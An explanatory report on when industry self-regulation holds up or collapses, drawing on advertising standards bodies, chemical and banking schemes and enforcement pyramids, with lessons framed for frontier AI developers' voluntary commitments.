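# When industry self-regulation has held up and when it collapsed, with lessons for AI developers

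## What industry self-regulation is and why firms agree to it

In industry self-regulation, firms or their trade association write and apply the rules for the firms' own conduct. Advertisers, drug manufacturers, chemical companies, nuclear plant operators and egg producers have tried it. The firms usually also pay for a body that hears complaints or inspects members. A private body that makes and enforces rules for its members is a self-regulatory organisation, and it often works under a public regulator. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

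An American scheme against unwanted sales calls is a simple example of industry self-regulation. From 1985 the Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, kept a free list that consumers could join if they didn't want calls from its members. It could penalise only those members. According to *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), an OECD review of consumer schemes, the government found the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties.

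Under co-regulation, the law gives an industry body the duty or power to apply rules. Australia's telecoms industry association drafts consumer codes, but under the Telecommunications Act 1997 the communications regulator can register a code only after consultation with the public, consumer representatives and the competition authority. The European Union's AI Act is partly similar. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice, which industry helps to write, to turn its general requirements into concrete duties.

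In a certification scheme, an outsider confirms that a firm or product meets a standard. Britain's SALSA scheme began when a retail executive noticed how much the company was spending on vetting small suppliers. Auditors now check each supplier once, against requirements that many retailers share. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, treats certification as a type of self-regulation. The categories overlap, since an industry body can require its members to be certified.

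A single company's policy differs from industry self-regulation because the company can change it without anyone else's agreement, and it does not bind competitors. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists these frameworks among its cases of industry self-regulation, but each is one company's own policy. Under ordinary regulation, the state writes and enforces the rules, and companies cannot opt out. An example is California's frontier AI law, SB 53, whose implementation is the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026).

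### The bodies compared

Advertising standards authorities apply a code that typically requires advertisements to be honest and decent. Consumers and rival companies can complain, and an adjudicator, who may be a person or a panel, decides whether the advertisement broke the code. Some authorities also give "copy advice", an opinion on an advertisement before it runs. In the United States, if an advertiser ignores the National Advertising Division's recommendations, the division can refer it to the Federal Trade Commission, a public agency.

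Medicines marketing codes govern how drug companies promote their products, mainly to doctors. The national industry association writes the code, and a committee rules on complaints. Britain, Canada, Australia and Sweden have such systems. *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* traces criticism of them back to 1990, much of it about weak penalties.

Platform safety consortia are newer and work differently. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the best known, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, in 2017. Members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that one platform can recognise a file another has found. The consortium relies little on complaints against members and influences companies mainly by controlling who may join and use the shared tools.

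Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliged them to make. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts (Biden-Harris Administration, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored sixteen signatories on their conduct. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'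 safety commitments*). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Other promises are looser. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call in November, but a French safety group said it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The principles that King Charles set out in December with Nvidia, OpenAI and others do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system (The Straits Times, 2026, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*). The industry lacks a body with power over its members, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan one modelled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

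### Why competitors bind themselves

Restraint costs money, so a firm in a competitive market needs a reason to accept it. One reason is that outsiders cannot easily tell firms apart. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes an industry's reputation as a commons, a resource that all the firms share and any of them can damage. The paper collects evidence from share prices. When one pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, the shares of fifty rivals fell by about 1 per cent, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company doing the recalling. Regulators can also fail to distinguish between firms. The US government could not establish which chemical firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all of them for the clean-up.

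A disaster at one firm makes the risk to the others obvious. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose founding chairman said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee". Chemical companies created Responsible Care, a code on environment, health and safety, after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical firm did more damage to the others after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care existed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the same risk among frontier AI developers, where one company's carelessness could devastate the whole industry.

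Firms also want to forestall legislation. Brookings' *A Public Role for the Private Sector* lists a high risk of government regulation first among the circumstances in which more self-regulation is likely. One study reviewed by McEntaggart and colleagues found that the possibility of government action affected the strictness of an industry's own rules more than damaging publicity did. Sometimes there is an explicit bargain, in which the industry tightens its code and the regulator holds off. In 2010 the US communications regulator proposed a rule against "bill shock", unexpectedly large mobile phone bills. The wireless industry's association revised its code to give customers free usage alerts, and the regulator put its rule on hold while reserving the right to return to it. But the threat of legislation can fail to produce better self-regulation, as when British pub companies missed a government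 deadline for improving their codes and were put under a statutory code in 2016.

Firms also agree to self-regulation to protect themselves from rivals who cheat. A company that advertises honestly loses sales to one that exaggerates, so it may welcome a body to which it can report the other. A level playing field is a stated purpose of many of the schemes in the OECD's review. Protection from rivals can also be unfair, because established firms can write standards that newcomers struggle to meet.

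The last motive is to gain a label that buyers trust. British egg sales fell in the 1990s over salmonella, and producers responded with the Lion mark, which requires vaccinated hens, traceable eggs and regular independent audits. About 85 per cent of British eggs now come from the scheme, and in 2017 the food safety regulator told vulnerable people that they could safely eat runny Lion eggs. But a label earns firms nothing if shoppers do not know it. Members of a French food safety programme could not charge more because only other businesses recognised the logo.

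### The free-rider problem

All these motives except the label share a weakness, which is that firms benefit even if they did nothing to earn it. Suppose an industry has ten firms. Restraint costs a firm 3 million a year, and each firm that restrains itself improves the common reputation, which adds 1 million to the value of every firm in the industry, including its own. If all ten comply, each gains 10 million and spends 3 million, leaving it 7 million better off. But a firm that quietly stops saves 3 million and loses only 1 million, so it ends up 9 million better off. Every other firm has the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, the whole gain disappears.

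A free rider is a firm that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. It can stay outside the scheme, as telemarketers outside the Direct Marketing Association did, or it can join, display its membership and carry on as before. Joining without changing is harder to spot and arguably worse, since membership then misleads the public. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a 1999 study of Responsible Care found that members were cutting toxic emissions more slowly than non-members, at a time when the programme had neither effective outside inspection nor a way to punish anyone.

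The economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin concluded in the 1960s that voluntary arrangements of this sort would not arise. Elinor Ostrom showed that they do. Fishers, foresters and groundwater users have sustained shared resources where they could negotiate rules, monitor one another and punish cheats. Each of these steps is harder for companies. Much of what a company does is hidden from its competitors, and antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, often stops an industry body from punishing members.

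Some industries have therefore asked the state to compel firms to comply because they could not do so themselves. According to one account, American railroads sought federal regulation in the 1880s because their private agreements to stop price-cutting kept breaking down. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) summarise this account in *Organizations, Regulation, and Economic Behavior*, but other historians dispute it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts free riding among AI developers too, because a developer that cuts corners gains an advantage while its competitors bear much of the risk.

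### The case for and the case against

Defenders of self-regulation argue that an association can amend a code faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and that the people writing the code know the product. They add that business bears most of the costs, and that in advertising a private body can act where constitutional protection of speech limits the government. The strongest argument may be that self-regulation can work across borders. "Firms can regulate where nations cannot," the management scholar Andrew King says in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. Stephen Maurer, in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, credits private initiatives with a 97 per cent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide, and points out that once some companies follow a standard, it is hard for others to claim they can't afford to.

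However, firms that write their own rules have an obvious conflict of interest and tend to write easy ones, a pattern McEntaggart and colleagues report in food and alcohol marketing in several countries. They add that an easy rule most of an industry follows may do more good than a strict one few firms accept. Public health researchers are more critical. *Healthy people and healthy profits?* quotes a Lancet group's conclusion about industry self-regulation and public-private partnerships, that "there is no evidence of their effectiveness or safety". *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* attributes the poor record of such agreements to vague promises, limited monitoring and the absence of many relevant companies. Bowen (2019) finds growing evidence across industries that self-regulatory schemes too often fail to solve the problem they were set up to address.

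A scheme that does little can still do harm if it delays a law that would have worked. In the early 1990s tens of thousands of Americans found charges on their telephone bills for information lines they had thought were free. The two industry associations opposed regulation and drew up their own plan, with price disclosure and a ban on misleading advertisements. Deception remained widespread, and Congress legislated in 1992. King worries about a subtler form of this harm, in which regulators and the public give such programmes "undue credence".

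### The conditions scholars have proposed

Both sides can cite real cases, which suggests that a scheme's design and surroundings matter more than the general idea of self-regulation. King, comparing several programmes, argues that self-regulation needs credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders, transparency and third-party verification. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, put more weight on an industry's morality and on making responsibility part of how firms work, alongside outside pressure and the roles of the state and third parties. The OECD lists seventeen factors, from the number of firms in the market to public awareness of the scheme. Maurer thinks private standards work only where big customers can impose them on suppliers with high fixed costs and thin margins.

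Much of this comes down to the following conditions, each of which the cases of advertising, medicines, platforms and other industries can test:

- Law in reserve: a public authority can act against a firm when the industry body fails to bring it into line.
- Rules that suit the members: compliance costs a firm less than it gains, so that most comply without a fight.
- Independent judges: the adjudicator does not owe a living to the firms under judgment.
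- Sanctions: breaking the code carries a cost, such as bad publicity, a charge, suspension or expulsion.
- Audits: an outsider checks, against stated criteria, whether a firm does what it says it does.
- Coverage: firms that the code binds carry on most of the relevant activity.
- Transparency and informed stakeholders: buyers, investors or campaigners can see how firms behave, and know enough to reward the good ones.

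The OECD's list deserves some caution. It draws on earlier work by consumer agencies, and governments, businesses and other interested parties supplied the 23 accompanying case studies, mostly without independent evaluation. The case studies also leave out areas where self-regulation had not worked. Schemes that collapsed may also have had clear objectives and strong leadership, so identifying which conditions made the difference requires comparing them with schemes that held up.

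## What counts as holding up and what counts as collapse

People who disagree about whether a scheme has worked are often measuring different things. According to *Many Failures*, the World Privacy Forum's 2011 history of privacy self-regulation in the United States, the schemes had no benchmark for success, such as membership, market share or actual enforcement.

### Four measures

Survival means the self-regulatory body still exists and still applies its code. Coverage is how much of the industry the code binds. Compliance is how far the firms it binds obey it. The harm measure is whether there is less injury, deception or pollution than there would have been without the scheme.

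A scheme can do well on survival, coverage and compliance and still fail to reduce harm. In a hypothetical case, the makers of portable gas heaters set up a safety body after a run of carbon monoxide poisonings. Fifteen years later the body still operates, and its members make 95 per cent of the heaters sold. Its code requires a warning label, which inspectors find on 98 per cent of members' heaters. Sales have not changed, but there are still forty poisonings a year, as there were at the start, because few owners read the label. An automatic shut-off would have prevented the poisonings, but it would have cost money and the code never required one.

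A code can reduce harm even when compliance is low. If the code had required a shut-off that always worked, and only half of the members' heaters had one, there would still be about nineteen fewer poisonings a year.

Weak rules seem to be common. In *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, used published assessments to score 161 voluntary schemes on whether they met their targets, whether the targets were ambitious enough for the policy goal, and how many firms took part. It found that 82 per cent of the schemes did poorly on at least one count. They did worst on ambition, where 78 per cent of those assessed scored low, compared with 64 per cent for meeting targets and 57 per cent for participation. The RSPB campaigns for environmental law, so it is not a neutral judge, but it published the scores for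 each scheme.

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance resembled the heater makers' body. More than 138 banks, with over 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets within eighteen months of joining. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) checked the promise against European loan records. Compared with other banks, members did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted, and the estimates rule out any effect larger than 2.6 per cent. Nor did they expand finance for renewable power, and their borrowers were no more likely to reduce emissions. The banks' own ratings for environmental and social conduct did improve after they joined. The study covers only the alliance's first few years, and many of the targets were for 2030, but it found no sign that members had started moving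 towards them.

### Three forms of collapse

A self-regulatory scheme collapses when the body that runs it closes for any reason other than having finished its work, when so many members leave that its code no longer applies to most of the relevant activity, or when a law replaces it.

The banking alliance went through a mass exit and then closed. It had nearly 150 members at its peak and began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law. A plan in August 2025 would have kept the alliance as a source of guidance without members, but a vote in October ended its operations immediately, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

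The sister group for asset managers survived by giving up its main requirement. It suspended its work in January 2025 and announced new terms in October, without the commitment for members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025). Counting it as a success because it survived would lead to the wrong lesson, since on the harm measure it now promises less than the banking alliance did.

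Law replaced the British pub companies' codes and the American industry's plan for telephone information lines. Replacement can also be partial. When Parliament restricted advertising for less healthy food from January 2026, Britain's advertising body kept operating and prepared to apply the new restrictions, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. Replacement can be good for the public when a voluntary scheme serves as a trial run, as RSPB suggests, and the law builds on its lessons.

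A self-regulatory body that keeps running but has no effect is harder to detect than one that collapses. Closures make the news, but the heater makers' body could continue for decades before anyone compared its annual reports with hospital records.

### Why complaint counts mislead

Many self-regulatory bodies publish the number of complaints they receive and uphold. A low number can mean good conduct, but it can also mean that people did not notice the breach, did not know where to complain or did not bother.

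Suppose that companies run 10,000 advertisements in a year and the industry body upholds complaints against 30 of them. It could announce that 99.7 per cent of advertisements gave no cause for concern. Researchers then draw 1,000 of the same 10,000 at random, check each against the code and find that 200 break it. That is 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so roughly 2,000 of the year's advertisements broke the code. The complaints system dealt with 30 of those 2,000, or 1.5 per cent. The relation is:

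upheld complaints = advertisements × share that break the code × chance that a breach leads to an upheld complaint

30 = 10,000 × 0.20 × 0.015

The next year the body publicises its complaints form. Conduct improves, and a new random sample puts the share of breaches at 15 per cent. But a breach now has a 4 per cent chance of leading to an upheld complaint, so the body upholds 60 complaints. Upheld complaints have doubled even though breaches have fallen by a quarter.

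Something like this may have happened with British influencers, who are supposed to label paid posts as advertising. Complaints to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) about influencer advertisements rose from 1,969 in 2019 to 3,566 in 2024. Spending on influencer advertising more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, which would push up complaints even if conduct had stayed the same. Meanwhile, on 122 Instagram accounts that the ASA monitored in both 2021 and 2024, the share of advertisements with a proper label rose from 35 to 49 per cent. The ASA changed its method between the two checks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

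The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) also examined a random sample of 212 accounts with at least 50,000 followers. It found 769 likely advertisements, of which 331 (43 per cent) had no adequate label. Complaints are a poor guide to this kind of breach, because a follower who can't tell that a post is an advertisement has no reason to report it. They are still useful for finding offenders, since accounts that had recently drawn complaints or sanctions had lower disclosure rates than the random sample.

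Complaint counts are also a poor way to compare countries. The British authority resolved over 40,000 complaints in 2025, while Ireland's Advertising Standards Authority counted 915 in its *Annual Report 2025*. Relative to population, the British figure is more than three times the Irish one, but that doesn't show that British advertising is three times worse. Many breaches never reach an adjudicator. Noel and Babor (2016), in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?*, cite an industry group's check of 15 European countries, which found 249 alcohol advertisements that broke the rules. Only 50 of them drew a complaint, and adjudicators upheld 15 complaints.

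The ASA has moved away from relying on complaints. In 2012 it spent 67 per cent of its regulatory resources on complaints casework and 5 per cent on looking for problems itself. By the end of 2025 complaints casework took 38 per cent and its own searches 45 per cent, and its software had scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements in a year. Scanning can find a post with a missing label, but it can't establish whether a face cream works, because that takes evidence from outside the advertisement.

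### The selection effect

Even an accurate measure of conduct does not show what caused it. Members may have differed from non-members before they joined, which is called a selection effect. Careful firms may join because complying with the code costs them little, while firms with a poor record may join because they need the reputation or the advice. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that nobody can know in advance whether this bias will make a programme look more or less effective than it is. In banking, larger lenders and those with more loans to polluting sectors were more likely to join the net-zero alliance.

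Here are invented figures for workplace injuries per 1,000 workers, before and after some of an industry's firms joined a safety scheme.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Non-members | 80 | 70 | −10 |

The best estimate of the scheme's effect is zero, because injuries fell by 10 among both members and non-members, perhaps because everybody bought safer machines. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. Looking only at the "after" column would credit the scheme with 30 fewer injuries, the gap between 70 and 40, and looking only at the members would credit it with 10. In a real case, an earlier version of Sastry and colleagues' bank study reported that members had reduced lending to the sectors they targeted, but not differently from banks outside the alliance.

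The method assumes that members would have followed the same trend as non-members if they had not joined. The assumption fails if a firm joins because it has already ordered safer machines. If non-members copy members' methods, the comparison understates what the scheme achieved.

Another approach uses an instrument, something that makes firms more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Suppose a trade association picks towns at random and invites the firms there to a recruitment meeting. In those towns 60 per cent of firms join, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. Injuries later average 56 per 1,000 workers in the invited towns and 60 in the others. Random selection made the towns alike on average, so the difference of 4 must come from the extra 40 per cent of firms that joined because of the meeting. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives a fall of 10 injuries per 1,000 workers at those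 firms.

Trade associations rarely assign membership at random, so researchers look for something that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant they are studying. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at the company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly reduce pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. The method fails if engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant, a possibility the two economists tested for statistically.

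A change in a programme's rules provides another test. Suppose the safety scheme in the table later makes inspections compulsory, and injuries fall from 40 to 30 among members and from 70 to 65 among non-members. Members' injuries fell by 10 and non-members' by 5, so the inspections get credit for the difference of 5. The members had already joined, so their reasons for joining matter less, though firms that dislike inspections may leave and make the remaining membership look better. Responsible Care made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used that change to study emissions at 821 plants in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic used it to study accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

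All these methods need non-members to compare with members. In concentrated industries, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, nearly every firm tends to join at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. High coverage is good for a scheme, but it makes the scheme's effect harder to establish.

### Why a body's own figures differ from outsiders'

Whether self-regulation appears to hold up can depend on what is measured. The New Zealand Advertising Standards Authority's *2024 Annual Report* gives an industry compliance rate of 99 per cent, but this is compliance with the authority's decisions. The rate is useful evidence that advertisers obey rulings, but it doesn't cover advertisements that no one reported.

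The choice of sample matters as much. The British authority's random sample implied that 57 per cent of influencer advertisements had a proper label. The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) found proper labels on only 20 per cent of 276 travel advertisements from a hand-picked set of posts. Both figures can be right, but comparing figures from different samples can mislead. In their 2025 annual report, ASA and CAP (the Committees of Advertising Practice, which write the British codes) call the 57 per cent "a clear improvement" on the 35 per cent of 2021. But the 35 per cent came from the 122 monitored accounts, which had reached only 49 per cent by 2024, and the original study had warned against a direct comparison.

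Outside researchers, by contrast, tend to make choices that make self-regulation look worse. Some file complaints about advertisements that a panel has already judged to break the code, then count how many complaints succeed. This tests the adjudicator but doesn't estimate how many advertisements comply overall. The panel may also read a vague rule more strictly than the industry does. Noel and Babor, who are critical of the alcohol industry's high compliance rates, concede that there is no independent "gold standard" to check them against.

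### How few cases there are

Too few schemes have known results to show which features predicted success. RSPB could score fewer than a fifth of its 161 schemes on all three of its measures. McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources and found only one experimental study. They add that most schemes combine all or most of the usual design features, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Failures are also under-recorded, both in the OECD's case studies and elsewhere. The World Privacy Forum warns that some privacy schemes may have vanished without a public record.

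With so few cases, a coincidence can look like a pattern. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of four schemes that held up and four that collapsed has some irrelevant feature. The chance that the feature appears in all the successes and none of the failures, with at most one exception, is 9 in 256, or 3.5 per cent. Someone who tries seven such features has a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one that fits this well. With seventeen, the number of factors on the OECD's list, the chance is 46 per cent.

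RSPB's larger sample partly protects against this. Among schemes that ran alongside regulation or under a credible threat of it, 34 per cent scored medium or high on every measure assessed, compared with 8 per cent of the others. However, the others include schemes for which RSPB had no information about threats. RSPB also could not tell, for the vast majority of all 161 schemes, whether the scheme had caused the changes observed.

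## Law in reserve: how advertising standards bodies get compliance

Most advertisers obey Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, although it cannot fine anyone and, according to the law firm CMS, some people therefore regard it as a "soft" regulator. In the first half of 2025 it enforced 97 per cent of its formal investigations, up from 92 per cent a year earlier, according to ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025). One possible reason advertisers comply is law in reserve, the power of a public authority to step in when the industry body fails.

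### Referral, licence and threat

Law can back an industry code in three ways. Under a referral arrangement, the industry body refers a firm that won't comply to a public authority, which acts against the firm under existing law. Under a licence or contract, a regulator requires firms to follow the code as a condition of doing business. The OECD found this in financial services, where some firms must join a scheme to get an operating licence and can lose the licence for breaking the scheme's rules. The Gambling Commission can likewise close down British gambling companies whose advertising breaches their licence obligations, as ANA (2024), an American advertisers' association, warns its members. In the loosest form, a government threatens to legislate if an industry doesn't improve.

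A threat to legislate does little about free riders, because a new law would bind the whole industry. In an industry of a hundred similar firms, one firm's misconduct hardly changes the chance of a new law, so each firm still gains by leaving restraint to the rest. A referral or a lost licence, by contrast, hurts only the firm that misbehaved. No authority can act against anyone when a law is only threatened, so the threat is not strictly law in reserve. It can still push a trade association to tighten its code, as it did with American mobile phone bills.

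### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the standard theory of how to combine gentle and harsh measures. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, which is wide because most cases should end there. Above it are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up a level when a firm does not respond, and comes back down when the firm cooperates.

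Persuasion takes few resources and keeps the goodwill of firms that meant to comply anyway. Punishing those firms immediately can make them resentful and legalistic. But firms that calculate what they can get away with will exploit a regulator that only persuades, so the regulator needs harsher measures to fall back on.

The middle levels matter because a drastic penalty is hard to threaten credibly. A supermarket chain knows that no government would shut it down over one misleading discount, but it can believe the threat of a moderate fine. Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government can begin by trusting an industry to regulate itself, then require it to write rules that the state enforces, and finally impose its own rules if the industry abuses its freedom.

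The theory assumes that the regulator can see how a firm responds. This is easier with a few hundred chemical plants than with the many thousands of businesses that advertise online, some of which may disappear before a regulator contacts them.

### One complaint in Britain

Members of the public can complain to the ASA for free. Advertisers fund it through a voluntary levy, traditionally 0.1 per cent of spending on advertising space, so a £50,000 campaign contributes £50. A separate board, Asbof, collects the levy so that the ASA does not know who has paid. Asbof is now revising the funding model because the advertising market has changed greatly, and the ASA's chief executive wrote in the 2025 annual report that the industry and the platforms "cannot take for granted their stake" in regulating themselves.

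ASA staff first decide whether the advertisement may have broken the code. They close most cases without an investigation. If they find a problem that the company will readily fix, they can settle it informally. Otherwise they open a formal investigation and ask the lamp company for evidence that the lamp works. The ASA's council, most of whose members come from outside advertising, then rules on the case, and the ASA publishes the ruling with the company's name.

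ASA rulings published between mid-May and mid-August 2025 came an average of 167 days after the advertisement appeared, according to Taylor Wessing's *A visual guide to ASA rulings* (2025). Many campaigns are over by then, so a ruling's main value may be its effect on what the company and its competitors do next.

If the lamp company refuses to promise in writing to change or withdraw the advertisement, the case can go to a compliance team at the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP). Under CAP's *Non-broadcast compliance procedures*, the team usually gives a company that has already lost a ruling 24 hours to comply. It can then ask whoever carries the advertisement to take it down, normally without a second warning. Newspapers, poster companies and other media owners accept advertisements on terms that refer to the code, and Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo have volunteered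 to remove clear-cut breaches when CAP notifies them. The ASA also names persistent offenders on its website and sends media owners "Ad Alerts" about advertisers likely to break the rules, according to its *Codes and rulings*.

Some cases don't need a ruling. Advertising a prescription-only medicine to the public is unlawful, so CAP treats it as a clear-cut breach and typically gives the company five working days to remove the advertisement. When a whole sector is breaking a rule, CAP can send everyone in it an enforcement notice, usually with a month to comply.

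Refusing space does not stop the lamp company from making misleading claims on its own website, and this gap is large. According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2024*, 84 per cent of the advertisements that companies changed or withdrew that year were unpaid ones online, mostly claims on their own sites and social media accounts. If a company keeps making misleading claims there, the ASA's remaining step is to refer it to Trading Standards, the local government service that enforces consumer law.

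### What happens after a referral

Before 2013 the Office of Fair Trading, a national regulator, took referrals from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). Camden Council in London then took over, and since January 2019 a joint Trading Standards team from Buckinghamshire and Surrey has handled them. The ASA's *Case Handling Principles* require the ASA to exhaust its own remedies before it refers a case. After a referral, the Trading Standards team makes every decision, including whether to act. It starts by contacting the company directly or applying to have its website suspended. For more expensive action, it must usually ask its funder, National Trading Standards, for extra money.

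The penalties can be modest in practice, although an ASA leaflet, *How we enforce the advertising rules*, warns of unlimited fines and a criminal record. Errol Denton said he could cure diseases such as cancer and diabetes using blood tests and food. The ASA ruled against him, but he neither answered its investigations nor complied with its rulings, so it referred him. A court later fined him a total of £2,250 and gave him a Criminal Behaviour Order, according to National Trading Standards' *Man who claimed to cure cancer with blood test and food fined*. Breaching such an order is a crime, so the order probably constrained him more than the fine did.

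A referral can also work without a prosecution. In 2018 the ASA referred Viagogo, a large ticket resale site, over misleading prices. RPC's *ASA refers Viagogo to Trading Standards for misleading advertising* described this as a much tougher approach than the ASA had taken before. Within months Viagogo changed how it displayed its prices, and the ASA withdrew the referral.

Large companies now face a more direct risk. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Before then, the CMA had to take the company to court. In November 2025 it opened its first investigations under the new powers, into eight companies, including Viagogo. Trading Standards teams cannot impose these fines, but under their arrangement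 with the ASA, a case with wide effects on a market can go to the CMA instead. The CMA's fines add a missing step to the pyramid, between bad publicity and a court case.

### Broadcasting and the licence

If the lamp company had advertised on television, the ASA would have had more power, though over the broadcaster rather than the company. British television and radio stations need a licence from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the licence requires them to follow the advertising code and the ASA's rulings. Ofcom has contracted the everyday regulation of broadcast advertising to the ASA since 2004. If a station keeps running an advertisement that the ASA has ruled against, the ASA can refer the station to Ofcom, which can fine it or revoke its licence.

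A television station has far more to lose than an advertiser such as a lamp company, so stations check advertisements before showing them. Most television advertisements go through Clearcast, which the broadcasters own. The ASA upheld complaints in 15 of its 21 television rulings in 2025, according to its *Consistency with Clearance Centres 2025 Review*. That equals 0.03 per cent of the advertisements Clearcast saw in 2024, though the percentage leaves out any breach that never reached a ruling. Unlike a referral, clearance stops some misleading advertisements before anyone sees them.

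### The American version

In the United States, the National Advertising Division (NAD) does a similar job. The advertising industry created it in 1971, and it is now part of BBB National Programs, a non-profit organisation. Most of its cases come from competitors. For example, if one detergent maker claims that its product removes twice as many stains as the leading brand, the leading brand's maker can pay a filing fee and send the NAD its objections. The advertiser replies with its test results. The NAD's lawyers review the evidence and may recommend that the advertiser change or drop the claim. Either side can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board.

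Competitors make good complainants because they can judge a rival's laboratory tests better than ordinary shoppers can, but they have less reason to spend money challenging a false claim that doesn't reduce their sales. In Britain, by contrast, the public makes most of the complaints, and a single complaint can lead to an investigation.

The detergent maker can refuse to take part or ignore the recommendation. The NAD then usually refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC does not have to accept the NAD's view or pursue the case, but it gives such referrals attention, and some companies return to the NAD once the FTC contacts them. The NAD says voluntary compliance with its decisions exceeds 90 per cent. Like the ASA's 97 per cent, this figure measures only whether companies follow decisions.

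The FTC's penalties are weaker than its reputation suggests. It can normally order a company to stop a first deceptive advertisement, and it can seek civil penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use the method it had most often used to get money back for consumers. But an FTC order can bind a company for twenty years, and answering an investigation costs much more than changing a detergent advertisement.

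### How often each step is used

The ASA's figures for 2025 fit the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described. The ASA received 41,510 complaints, 7 per cent more than in 2024, and it counts several complaints about the same advertisement as one case. The table combines the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* with the referrals in National Trading Standards' *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), which cover a slightly different twelve months.

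| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 25,397 |
| Investigated, informally or formally | 3,177 |
| Formally investigated | 383 |
| Upheld, wholly or in part, after formal investigation | 279 |
| Referred to Trading Standards, April 2025 to March 2026 | 8 |

The referrals included a tax avoidance scheme, essay-writing services for students, fake driving licences and a device that supposedly destroys viruses. During the year Trading Standards closed two cases and passed one to another agency. In March 2026 it was investigating eight, some from earlier years. National Trading Standards mentions no prosecution among them.

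Companies changed or withdrew a much larger number of advertisements, 33,903 in 2024, because most of these changes do not start with a complaint. The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system accounted for 94 per cent of them. It collects online advertisements and uses AI to flag those that may break the rules, and staff then review them. Complaints accounted for the other 6 per cent, or about 2,000 advertisements.

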